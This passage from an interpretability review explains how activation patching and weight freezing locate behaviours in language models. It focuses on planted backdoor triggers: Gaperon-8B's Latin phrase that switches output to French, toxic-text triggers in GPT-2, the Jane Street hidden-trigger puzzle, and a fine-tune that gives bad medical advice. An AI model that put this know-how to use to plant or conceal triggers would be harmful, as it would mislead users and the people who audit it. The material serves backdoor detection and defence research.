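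Patching layers 12 to 16 together reliably reversed the choice in both directions. When the researchers decoded the residual stream after each layer, "London" remained unlikely until after layer 24. This suggests that the earlier layers bring in the choice, not the answer itself, and that layer 24 helps to retrieve the matching answer.

The researchers then looked for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that carries the choice. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a vector $u$ of length 1, so that copying only the component along $u$ from one prompt to the other would reverse the answer. To steer the model, they set this component to a constant $c$:

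$$\tilde h = h-(u\cdot h)\,u+c\,u$$

They removed the instruction from the prompt and steered with $c=6$ to make the model follow the context and $c=-6$ to make it ignore the context. The model gave both correct answers for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% with written instructions and no steering. Steering along the same direction gave 73% in the instruction-tuned model before the extra fine-tuning, far above that model's result with written instructions. Fine-tuning therefore probably did not create the mechanism from nothing.

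This is good evidence that later layers can use a single number in the residual stream to choose between the two sources, but weaker evidence about which component sets that number. The researchers patched only attention outputs and fine-tuned only attention weights, so they could not compare attention with feed-forward layers. The training method also favours any direction that reverses the answer, whether or not the model normally uses it.

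### States the network never reaches by itself

Freezing isolates a route by creating combinations of activations that ordinary inputs may never produce. In the toy network, let $a$ be A's signal (0 or 1) and $b$ be B's contribution (normally $5a$). Ordinary inputs produce only the states $(a, b) = (0, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$. Patching B alone produces $(0, 5)$, and patching A while freezing B produces $(1, 0)$.

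We can add a third block, C, which reads both values and contributes $0.8\,a\,(b-5a)$ to the logit difference. C contributes nothing on ordinary inputs, because $b=5a$, or when the researcher patches A or B alone. If the researcher patches A and freezes B while C can still respond, C contributes −4, the logit difference falls from −2 to −6, and recovery is −80%. A researcher might conclude that A has a second route that favours English, although no ordinary input uses it. Freezing C as well avoids the problem, because then no later block can respond to the unusual combination of values.

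Such states can also be informative, because finding out whether B's effect depends on A requires a state outside the normal relationship between them. Kadu and colleagues prove that if one component depends linearly on another, patching them one at a time cannot detect interactions like C's. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, patching both components together made an interaction of this kind more than ten times as visible, in mean square.

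Ordinary patching can cause the same problem, because the patched component and the rest of the network come from different runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural distribution. This can be harmless if the difference does not affect what later layers compute, but it can also activate routes that the model does not normally use.

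To test how easily this happens, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden routes in four models. The added units were inactive on every test prompt and activated only when an intervention produced an unusual state. Liu and Chen then trained directions to reverse the model's choice of "he" or "she", much as the context study did for its own choice. When the hidden routes worked by pushing individual units outside their normal range, they accounted for more than half of the decision in 81–100% of the successful interventions.

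The results for unmodified models were less concerning. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a subject-verb agreement task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

Liu and Chen propose checking a successful patch by rerunning it with every later feed-forward neuron kept within the range it shows on ordinary inputs with the same answer. If much of the logit difference disappears, the patch probably relied on an unnatural state. The check worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. None of the variants they tried solved this problem in every model.

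## Freezing weights: training one part of the network

Researchers can also freeze weights while a model is still learning the behaviour. To test single feed-forward layers on the French response to the Latin words, a researcher would start from a model without the trigger and take four steps:

1. Freeze every weight except those of one feed-forward layer.
2. Train the model on texts that switch to French after the Latin words, mixed with ordinary texts.
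3. Measure the logit difference with the real trigger, with fake triggers and with no trigger.
4. Go back to the starting model and repeat the training with a different layer.

*LinguaMap* (2026) describes a version of this method that updates a chosen subset of layers, typically the last few, and freezes the rest. The aim is to keep Qwen-3-32B and Bloom-7.1B answering in the intended language.

Suppose layer 10 learns the French response and layer 30 does not. It is tempting to conclude that the switch is in layer 10, but that runs together three questions:

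- **Where can the model learn the behaviour?** Training one layer at a time answers this directly.
- **Where does ordinary training put it?** This requires a model that trained with every layer free to change.
- **Where does the finished model compute it?** This requires interventions on that model's activations.

The layers that can learn a behaviour, the layers that ordinary training changes, and the parts of the network that the finished model relies on can all differ. For example, any layer from 5 to 20 might be able to learn the trigger on its own, while ordinary training spreads small changes over all 32 layers and the finished model relies on attention heads whose weights hardly changed.

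### Frozen weights, changed computation

Training an earlier layer can change a frozen layer's output on the same prompt, because it changes the frozen layer's input. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) describes this dependence for two layers, $i$ and a later one $j$. If $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ adds to a residual stream $h$, the stream after both layers is

$$h + g_i(h) + g_j(h) + \delta_{ij}(h), \qquad \delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big)-g_j(h)$$

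The last term is the part of layer $j$'s update that depends on layer $i$ having run first. Training layer $i$ can change this term even if layer $j$ is frozen.

For example, a ReLU neuron in a frozen layer 20 could have an alignment of 0.5 with French. If the Latin words give it a dot product of −1 before training, its activation is 0. If training layer 10 raises that dot product to 4, the neuron adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the logit difference, although its weights haven't changed.

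Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested how much these changed inputs matter by cutting them off. Aguilar froze a core of neurons in VGG-8, a small image network trained to classify photographs, and trained the rest to read digits. In one version, the trainable neurons kept their connections into the core. The other version removed those connections but kept the ones leading out of the core, so that the trainable neurons could still use the old features.

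Freezing the 70% of neurons that contributed most to later layers, and cutting their incoming connections, kept 57.3% accuracy on the photographs and let the network reach about 81% on the digits. Training the whole network at a low learning rate kept only 32.6% on the photographs. With the connections open, freezing 70% chosen by the same rule kept less accuracy on the photographs than freezing a random 70%, so choosing neurons by their contribution helped only when training could not alter their inputs. Even with the connections cut, freezing only 40% of the neurons kept just 18.5% accuracy on the photographs.

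In the transformer experiments, Aguilar left the paths through the residual stream open. One experiment taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts and measured its accuracy on the worst of three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25:

| Weights frozen during training | Accuracy on the worst test |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.577 |
| None | 0.263 |
| All attention | 0.356 |
| All attention and a random 35.2% of feed-forward weights | 0.426 |
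| All attention and a selected 35.2% of feed-forward weights | 0.502 |

Aguilar expected updates to the selected weights to disturb the layer's output the most. Every trained version learned about 99% of the facts. Freezing all the attention weights prevented less than a third of the damage. The rest occurred because the trainable feed-forward layers produced different outputs and the frozen weights received different inputs. These figures do not separate the two effects.

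An exploratory experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests that a behaviour can depend on components that training did not modify. The model had learned to give bad medical advice through an adapter on the feed-forward output matrix, which holds the neurons' write directions. The experimenter divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward neurons, then searched for a small group that would repair the advice if its activations were replaced with those from the original model. The search selected 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no feed-forward slices. With these 17 heads restored, an AI judge rated 27 of 36 answers safe, compared with 3 before and 30 for the original model.

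The training changed feed-forward weights, but attention heads carried much of the effect, so a researcher who knew only where the adapter was would have looked in the wrong kind of component. But this was one training run with a small test set, and the repair was not entirely specific to medicine. It also shifted scores on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for 17 random components, although accuracy on those questions stayed at 100%.

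### Training one block of layers at a time

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) runs a coarser version of the one-layer test. It places LoRA adapters in an early, middle or late block of eight layers in Llama-3.1-8B, or in all 32 layers. One of its five tasks is a conditional behaviour. The model has to learn 25 invented policies from ten examples each, and each policy calls for a certain action in a certain context.

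The test prompts included reworded versions of the training situations, new situations where the policy applied, and near misses where it did not.

| Trainable layers | Correct on familiar situations | Correct on new situations | Correct on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle eight | 88.0% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Late eight | 93.1% | 87.5% | 64.2% |
| All 32 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 89.6% |

On familiar situations, training only the late layers worked almost as well as training everything, but the late adapters got more than a third of the near misses wrong. They had learned the action but had not properly learned when to withhold it, which a behaviour switch also requires. A researcher who tested only familiar situations would probably have concluded that the late layers are enough.

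The middle layers also did better than the late ones on near misses in four other models, from the Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families. A model could score well on near misses by withholding the action too often, but the action was wrongly withheld on only 6.1% of the prompts where a policy applied. The pattern is therefore fairly well supported for blocks of layers, but less so for feed-forward layers in particular, because Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test them separately from attention.

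The other tasks gave different patterns. For invented facts, training the late block alone reached 52.1% on familiar questions, compared with 89.6% for training all layers together. If every block does poorly, each may have too little capacity or training data, so the result does not show that ordinary training spreads the behaviour widely. Differences between models explained 34.2% of the variation in these profiles, while differences between tasks explained 25.0%. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore warn against treating the blocks as separate modules for different kinds of learning.

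### Self-reports and the first layers of Qwen3-14B

Freezing some layers can also change what a model learns, even when the model does well on the training task. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau found this while studying whether models can describe their own preferences (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2026).

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with hidden preferences about one kind of product. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose between washing machines by weighing noise, price and three other attributes. The model saw pairs of products and learned to choose as the character would. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The training never included this question.

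Atkinson and colleagues calculated two correlations. Decision performance compares the preferences implied by the model's choices with the character's true preferences. Faithfulness compares the preferences implied by the choices with those the model reports. In Qwen3-32B, the two developed at different times:

| Training steps | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
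| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When the researchers removed the adapter layer by layer, the later version lost its preferences about five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggested that the model can report its preferences accurately only if they are available early enough for its existing mechanisms to put them into words.

The researchers tested this by freezing weights in Qwen3-14B. When all 40 of its layers were trainable, the model had learned to make the choices but could not report its preferences accurately. The researchers retrained it with adapters on only the first $k$ layers, for values of $k$ from 5 to 35. Decision performance reached at least 0.75 whenever $k$ was 10 or more, but the reports were markedly more faithful at $k$ = 10, 15 and 20 than when later layers could also change.

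Fewer trainable layers also mean fewer trainable parameters, which might have caused the improvement. To test this, the researchers reversed the experiment, freezing the first $k$ layers and training the rest. Faithfulness was about zero when they froze the first 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers, and negative when they froze 5, 10 or 15. Adapters on the first 10, 15 or 20 layers have as many parameters as adapters on the same number of final layers, but only the early ones led to accurate reports. The number of parameters therefore cannot explain the difference.

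This is good evidence that early layers can learn the preferences in a form the model can report. It is also evidence that unrestricted training of the same model arrived at a different solution. Both versions chose well, so a researcher who looked only at the choices could easily have missed the difference. However, all the training runs used the same random seed, and the adapters covered both attention and feed-forward layers.

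A further experiment shows that frozen weights can influence where new learning takes effect. The researchers froze the early and late versions of Qwen3-32B and trained a small adapter for one new character on top of each. Both adapters in a pair had the same data, settings and starting values. Across 32 pairs, gradient-based estimates of the adapters' importance for choosing products peaked at layer 49 on the early version and layer 38 on the late one. For the self-reports, they peaked at layer 38 on both versions.

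### Results that change with the random seed

The seed sets the model's random starting weights, the order of the training examples, or both. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found that changing the seed can change the role a layer appears to play. Billa trained a two-layer transformer with 405,000 parameters on eight tasks at once and froze one layer for the first 1,000 steps. The table gives the step at which accuracy reached 50% and stayed there, on the hardest version of each of three tasks.

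| Task | Neither layer frozen | First layer frozen | Second layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 1,800 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Modular arithmetic | 16,000 | 18,500 | 16,500 |
| Addition | 19,500 | 11,500 | 33,500 |

The addition results seem to show that early changes in the second layer are important and early changes in the first layer interfere. But with another seed, freezing either layer delayed addition, and a six-layer model showed no consistent pattern. Even without freezing, the timing varied widely. It was 7,500 steps in the paper's main results for a model of this size on the same addition task, 12,000 steps earlier than in the table. That gap is about as large as the effects of freezing. Billa concludes that the experiment is not reliable causal evidence about the layers' roles.

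The self-report results for Qwen3-14B also come from a single seed, but they are less likely to be due to chance because several neighbouring values of $k$ gave similar results and the reversed experiment supported the same conclusion. Repeating the training with new seeds would be a stronger check.

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* tested a 22-layer French model with nine seeds and eight tasks. The model benefited from a temporary phase of next-word prediction, reaching an average score of 61.6%. Freezing the first eight layers during that phase lowered the score to 59.3%, while freezing the next seven lowered it only to 61.2%. The benefit therefore seems to have depended on changes in the low layers.

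A layer can be necessary for learning something without transferring it to another network. When the researchers copied the trained low layers into a model that had not gone through this phase, that model performed worse. They think this happened because the later layers in each model had adapted to different early layers.

### Where unrestricted training puts a behaviour

If the original model is available, a researcher can subtract its weights from those of the trained model to see which ones changed. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle in which entrants looked for hidden triggers in language models. In the warm-up model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only the feed-forward weights differed from the original. One entrant multiplied these differences by about five, and the model began reciting the digits of the golden ratio in words. The intended trigger was a request for a certain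 number of decimal places of π, although other questions about digits also set it off.

In the three main puzzle models, based on the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the same entrant found changes only in attention weights. One of these models ran Conway's Game of Life when the prompt was a bare grid of symbols. Changing either kind of component can therefore install a trigger. The location of the changes in these models probably reflects which weights the designers made trainable, so it is poor evidence of where unrestricted training would have put the behaviour.

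When every layer has changed, subtraction does not show which changes matter. Researchers can instead combine layers from the original and trained models. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used this approach to find out whether late layers work independently of the early layers that trained alongside them. Let $Y(U,L)$ be the logit difference between the trained model's preferred token and the original's, with early layers $U$ and late layers $L$. Each can come from the original base model ($B$) or its trained descendant ($D$):

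$$C = \big[Y(U_D,L_D)-Y(U_D,L_B)\big]-\big[Y(U_B,L_D)-Y(U_B,L_B)\big]$$

This is the interaction term from the two-by-two test, applied to layers from two models instead of activations from two prompts. If $C$ is near zero, the trained late layers work equally well after either set of early layers. If $C$ is positive, they work better after the early layers from their own model.

| Trained model | Effect of its late layers after the base model's early layers | Effect after its own early layers | $C$ |
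|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on maths prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

In OpenMath2, the late layers had learned something substantial that worked without the retrained early layers, whereas in the instruction-tuned models most of the late layers' effect depended on the retrained early layers. The size of a change in the late layers is therefore a poor guide to whether it works on its own.

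Zhou then ran a controlled experiment that closely resembles training a trigger. Two sets of LoRA adapters learned to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One set learned from ordinary instructions that named the format, and the other from arbitrary codes such as "::DAX::" that meant nothing to the base model. Both followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time on new problems.

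Learning the codes increased $C$ by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, relative to learning from instructions. The increase occurred with all three seeds in both models and ranged from 2.1 to 9.5. In two of the three Llama runs, $C$ was still negative after learning the codes, so an arbitrary trigger does not always make the late layers depend on the retrained early ones. Still, the result is a reason to expect that ordinary training on a phrase like Gaperon-8B's Latin words would involve both early and late layers, which an experiment that trained only the late layers could not reproduce.

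Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, swapped layers to study models that got worse during fine-tuning at telling human-written German textbook summaries from AI-generated ones. The table gives results for Apertus, a 32-layer model. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means that the model tends to rank the two kinds of text in the wrong order.

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | Sensitivity |
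|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The score depended mostly on which model supplied the first eight of the 32 layers. Both attention and feed-forward layers contributed. However, the last combination did much worse than either complete model, so the swap did more than transfer an existing behaviour. In Apertus, six of 18 such combinations scored reliably outside the range of the two complete models.

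On a control task about facts, all the Apertus combinations stayed close to that range, which suggests that swapping layers does not damage the models in general. But both models did well on the facts, while their judgements of the summaries were close to chance and easier to disturb. On a second set of texts, made up of short chat messages, the base model's first eight layers removed the effect of fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model's first eight layers did not produce it. Laubrock cautions that the swaps "do not by themselves show that the difference is computed there".

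In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) patched activations between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, Chaudhury singled out one middle layer. But patching a whole hidden state doesn't show that training changed that layer's weights in an important way, or that training that layer alone would have been enough.

### Toxic-language triggers in GPT-2

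In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, an early study of planted triggers, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) compared ablation with weight freezing and got conflicting answers about feed-forward layers. They fine-tuned the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium on book passages. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word phrase and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. A classifier then gave the fine-tuned model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.29 when the prompt contained the phrase and 0.03 when it did not.

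The researchers ablated feed-forward layers in the trained model one at a time by setting each layer's output to an average. In a separate experiment, they repeated the fine-tuning with certain feed-forward layers frozen. The table gives the toxicity on prompts with the trigger.

| Feed-forward layer | Ablated after training | Frozen during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
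| 13 | Little effect | 0.14 |
| 16 | Little effect | 0.12 |
| 22 | Little effect | 0.12 |

Lamparth and Reuel concluded from the ablations that early feed-forward layers matter most. Yet freezing any of the tested layers during training, early or late, weakened the trigger by about half. Even freezing layer 22 weakened it, although the finished model hardly depended on that layer. Lamparth and Reuel explain that freezing changes what training can achieve, so the model may learn a different mechanism.

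The strongest freezing condition, which fixed the word embeddings and feed-forward layers 2 and 3, reduced toxicity to 0.10. The researchers proposed freezing as a partial defence when training data might contain planted triggers.

Smaller, three-layer models gave a result closer to the one-layer test. With all feed-forward layers frozen, they learned only a weak trigger and needed 50% more training. The best triggers appeared when the researchers froze everything except the embeddings and the first feed-forward layer, so one feed-forward layer can be a good place to learn a trigger, at least in a tiny model whose embeddings can also change. This does not rule out other parts of the network. Lamparth and Reuel suggested that adapters on attention alone should make models more resistant to triggers, but changes to attention can also hold a trigger, as the DeepSeek models in the Jane Street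 puzzle show.

### Controls for a freezing experiment

**Equal parameter counts.** The feed-forward layers of most models are all the same size, so they are easy to compare with each other. Comparing a feed-forward layer with attention is harder because their adapters can differ in size. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on a layer's three feed-forward matrices have about twice as many parameters as adapters of the same rank on its four attention matrices. A researcher can correct this by roughly doubling the rank of the attention adapters. Ramnauth and Scassellati made a similar correction when comparing blocks with the whole network, using rank 32 in eight layers to match the total for rank 8 in 32 layers. Their main results largely held.

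Each condition, including the one with nothing frozen, needs several training runs with different seeds. If unfrozen runs differ from one another by 12,000 steps, a delay of 14,000 steps in a single frozen run is weak evidence that freezing caused the delay. Using more test prompts doesn't solve this, because testing one trained model on a thousand prompts still gives results for only that model.

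After training only layer 10, the researcher should reverse the freezing by freezing only layer 10 and training everything else. If the model learns the French response both times, layer 10 is a possible location but not a necessary one. If it learns only when layer 10 can change, the evidence that the behaviour depends on that layer is much stronger. For blocks of layers, reversed freezing can also allow a comparison with equal parameter counts, as it did in Qwen3-14B.

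Layers may learn at different speeds, so the researcher should train them to the same success rate before comparing how they respond to fake triggers or to ablation. For example, if layer 10 reaches 95% after 500 steps and layer 30 after 5,000, a comparison at 1,000 steps would make layer 30 look incapable of learning the trigger. The researcher should report the number of steps separately. If one layer never reaches 95%, the researcher should try both a higher learning rate and a higher adapter rank before ruling it out, because either might help it reach that rate.

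## A trigger that switches a model from English to French

Retraining Gaperon-8B with one layer frozen would be very expensive, because its developers planted the trigger during pretraining on trillions of tokens. The evidence therefore comes from interventions on the finished model. Three 2026 studies by overlapping teams at the French research institute Inria trace the signal from the Latin trigger words to the French output.

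The trigger is well suited to this kind of study. Researchers know the exact words ("Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat"), can easily score the output, and don't have to make a model do anything harmful. The developers planted it in models of three sizes, along with a second trigger that switches to German. *Gaperon* gives the success rates on 1,000 passages:

| Model size | French trigger | German trigger |
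|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The most detailed of the three studies is by Kulumba and colleagues, who analysed only the French trigger in the 8B model. Their experiments on the German trigger gave inconsistent results, probably because the model had seen little German.

The experiments used four kinds of input: English passages with the trigger, the same passages without it, the same passages with the nine trigger tokens scrambled, and ordinary French sentences. The French sentences served only as a reference for comparing internal representations. Most experiments used 100 prompts. The model favoured French tokens on 98% of the prompts with the trigger and 12% of those with the scrambled trigger.

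### Early layers assemble the trigger

The information about the trigger starts out spread over nine token positions. To find out at which layers it reaches the last one, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's starting vectors with noise, then restored the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Recovery was about 1% at layer 3 (layers are numbered 0 to 31) and rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Restoring all the trigger positions gave about 100% recovery even at layer 0. The model therefore seems to gather the information at the last position in roughly layers 3 to 7.

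Many attention heads contribute to this. None of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3% alone, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. With scrambled triggers, every head's effect was close to zero.

The researchers suggest that these heads first combine the tokens of each Latin word, then add the three words' contributions at the last position. This would explain why most changes of word order hardly matter, since the order of addition does not affect a sum. It doesn't explain why completely reversing the words lowers the success rate to 69.8%, which the researchers suggest happens because the reversed positions conflict with what later heads normally receive.

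Noise was a poor baseline for the early layers. In six of ten test cases, it made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other broken text. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated some measurements on 30 prompts, using the starting vectors of common English words instead of noise. Recovery at layer 3 was now 47%, so the exact depth at which the model combines the parts of the trigger is uncertain. For the last feed-forward layer, the two methods gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other.

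### A signal that language probes miss

Next, Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but on triggered passages they gave French a probability near zero in layers 17 to 26 and close to 1 only at the last layer. Yet corrupting the residual stream at the last position in any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the stream must have contained a signal that the probes did not detect.

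Warnings about probes, such as the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, usually concern the opposite error, where a probe finds information that the model never uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by ablating parts of the activations that a probe relied on. The output changed much more when the model also relied on the ablated parts than when only the probe did. In Gaperon-8B, the probe finds nothing although the model uses the information, so a negative probe result cannot rule out a layer either.

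Kulumba and colleagues propose that the trigger's signal travels through the middle layers in a direction perpendicular to the one that separates French from English. Their geometric evidence is weak because the French–English direction was consistent across sentence pairs only in layers 0 to 5, and was poorly defined in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to detect. They acknowledge this and rely mainly on the interventions.

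A simpler explanation may be that the probes learned to detect the language of the text so far, rather than the language of the next word. The two always matched in the probes' training sentences, but they differ in a triggered passage, where the text is mostly English and the next word is French. A probe that had learned the language of the text would correctly output "English" there. Training probes on translation prompts, where English text leads to French output, could test this.

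### Negative scores in the middle layers

When Kulumba and colleagues patched feed-forward layers one at a time from the triggered run into the corrupted run, layers 5 to 30 all had negative recoveries, between −5% and −20%. Taken literally, the negative values mean that each of these layers makes French less likely.

The researchers call these scores an artefact, because the patched layer's output comes from a run with the trigger while everything around it comes from a run without the trigger. For example, if the trigger adds a signal of 10 to the residual stream and a middle layer reduces it by 2, the remaining 8 is still enough to produce French. The run without the trigger has no signal to reduce, so inserting the layer's output there leaves −2 and makes French less likely.

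Zhang and Nanda's results give some support to this explanation. In GPT-2 small, an attention head that normally helps with a task received a negative score when they corrupted the input with noise, but not when they swapped tokens. However, another head in the same model does suppress the right answer, so a negative score can be genuine. The rerun with English words included only the last feed-forward layer, so it does not show whether the middle layers' scores depend on the noise.

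Patching in the opposite direction, by inserting a middle layer's corrupted output into a triggered run, would help show whether the layer normally holds the signal back, as in the example, or helps it. French would become more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

The second result is possible despite the negative scores, because a layer may help only when combined with the signal from earlier layers. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the middle feed-forward layers contribute nothing constructive to the signal, but patching in one direction cannot establish that.

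### Is the last feed-forward layer the switch?

The last feed-forward layer recovered 62% of the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across prompts. Attention in layer 17 had the next largest effect, 22%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. These percentages are not shares of a whole, because the negative scores of the 26 middle feed-forward layers add up to at least −130%. Kulumba and colleagues nevertheless add the 62% and 22% and attribute the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions.

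The researchers describe the last feed-forward layer as a readout that processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly correlational. At the last layer, the probes classify both triggered passages and ordinary French sentences as French. Patching the layer's output from an ordinary French sentence into an English passage would test the claim directly, but the researchers did not do this.

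We can also use the patching result to estimate the two-by-two table for a switch. Because this is the last layer, removing its triggered state lowers the score by as much as inserting that state raises it, provided the final normalisation stays fixed. The median logit difference was about −0.9 with noise and +5.5 with the real trigger, a gap of 6.4. The layer accounts for 62% of that gap, or about 4.0.

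| Input | Last feed-forward layer, untriggered state | Last feed-forward layer, triggered state |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger replaced with noise | −0.9 | +3.1 |
| Real trigger | +1.5 | +5.5 |

If the layer were a switch, the two rows would be identical. But the real trigger adds 2.4 whichever state the layer is in, because about 38% of the gap is already in the residual stream when the layer runs. With the real trigger and the layer in its untriggered state, the score would still favour French. The layer therefore seems to carry much of the difference without being a switch, even before considering where the decision arises.

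This estimate is rough because it combines medians with an average recovery, and because the lower left figure would be about +1.5 with noise but only +0.6 with English words. A single logit difference also cannot show whether the model would go on to write in French. Patching the layer in both directions and letting the model generate whole sentences would be a better test.

### Corrupting the last position

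Corrupting the residual stream at the last position of the triggered passage stopped the switch at every layer. Corrupting it with noise removed more than 100% of the gap, so the result favoured French even less than the fully corrupted input did. Using English words instead removed about 95%. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels only through this position.

After the last layer, this result would hold for any trigger, and at layer 0 the corruption destroys one of the nine trigger tokens. The middle layers are more informative because attention could use the other eight trigger positions to rebuild the signal, but it evidently does not rebuild enough to restore French.

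This locates the signal at a token position but doesn't identify a layer or component that controls it. The effect also isn't specific to the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues found that corrupting this position could produce nonsense, whichever method they used, but they didn't measure the damage systematically.

### Attention heads shared with ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues studied the attention heads of all three Gaperon models, using 1,000 English passages and their translations. In the 8B model, the ten most important heads for the trigger included five of the ten most important for ordinary text in the case of French, and six in the case of German. Two random lists of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

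Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in these models, involved many of the same heads, so these heads seem to help set the output language in general. In the 8B model, the head that overlapped most was in layer 27. Its average output after the French trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with its average output in ordinary French text (1 would mean the same direction), so the two signals are related but far from identical.

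Ablating the shared heads made German continuations noticeably harder for the models to predict but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that extensive training on French gave these models other ways to produce it. The heads can therefore carry the French signal without being necessary for the switch.

### Detecting the trigger and controlling the language

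In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for more precise targets than a whole layer or position. They used sparse autoencoders to split each activation into a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They searched for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or general text. They then tested whether ablating these features stopped the trigger from working, and whether adding a feature to an English prompt without the trigger produced French.

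These are the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model:

| Where the features come from | Detection score (1 is perfect) | French output after adding a feature | Fall in French output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Feed-forward layer | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |

The feed-forward layer contains a perfect detector of the trigger, but neither adding nor ablating the layer's features has much effect on the output language. This is strong evidence that good detection does not imply control. It is weaker evidence that this layer is not a carrier, because the sparse autoencoder may not capture everything the layer contributes.

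The comparison with the residual stream is also uneven. The stream already contains the signal from earlier layers, so ablating features in a single layer's output leaves most of that signal in place. Antoun and colleagues tested feed-forward features only in layers 15 and 26, so they did not directly test the last feed-forward layer.

The team trained four autoencoders on layer 15's residual stream, and the results varied. Two reproduced the stream so poorly that the French trigger stopped working before any ablation. With the other two, ablation reduced French output by 79 and 61 points. Adding a feature produced French on 89% of prompts with one of these but only 4% with the other. The evidence that these features can stop the trigger is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can replace it.

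Successful replacement does not show that the trigger uses the same feature, because a direction in the residual stream can evidently make the model write French whether or not the trigger normally acts through it. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed the trigger, and one of the resulting features produced French on 91% of prompts.

In the autoencoder with the 89% result, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and German triggers. It seems to indicate that a trigger is present, but not which one, so something else must determine whether the model switches to French or German.

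The features from the residual stream after the last layer mostly promoted common French words. Adding them produced French on at most 3% of prompts, and ablating them did not reduce the model's use of French. Antoun and colleagues interpret them as traces of a language already determined in earlier layers. But the complete residual stream at this point determines the next word, so these results show only that the selected features were not enough to control it.

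### How the three accounts fit together

Kulumba and colleagues emphasise many weak heads in early layers, while Lasnier and colleagues emphasise a few heads in late ones. These results are compatible, because Kulumba and colleagues measured individual heads only in layers 3 to 6 and so could not have found the head in layer 27. Lasnier and colleagues also patched whole layers and found that the 8B model forms its representation of the trigger in the first 7.5–12.5% of its depth, or by about layer 4. That is slightly earlier than the experiments with noise suggest, but it fits the 47% recovery at layer 3 with English words. Both of these matching results came from experiments that replaced the trigger with real tokens.

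The studies seem to disagree about how separate the trigger is from ordinary French. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that it takes over existing language components, whereas Kulumba and colleagues find a signal in the middle layers that a probe does not classify as French. Both could be right about different depths. The last layer where the probes miss the signal is layer 26, and the shared head is in layer 27. The signal may keep its own form until it joins the ordinary route to French in layer 27, but none of the studies tests this directly.

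Antoun and colleagues found some further evidence of a controllable signal in the middle layers. In separate experiments on the residual stream, adding a feature worked best at layer 22, where it produced French on 54% of prompts. Layer 22 is well inside the range where the probes predicted "English".

The role of layer 17 remains unexplained. Kulumba and colleagues found that its attention had the second-largest effect, and Lasnier and colleagues found that one of its heads stood out for both triggers. When Kulumba's team blocked attention to the trigger tokens, layer 17 again appeared important, along with layer 0. These results are hard to reconcile with the team's description of the middle layers as merely passing the signal on. But setting layer 17's attention output to zero did not reliably stop the trigger, and the effect varied widely between prompts.

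### Other models and other triggers

The three studies support one another on several points, but they are not independent replications because they share authors, models and triggers. The patching results for feed-forward layers come only from the French trigger in the 8B model. Details vary even within the Gaperon family; in the smallest model, the German trigger's representation first appears at an intermediate token and reaches the last token only around layer 12.

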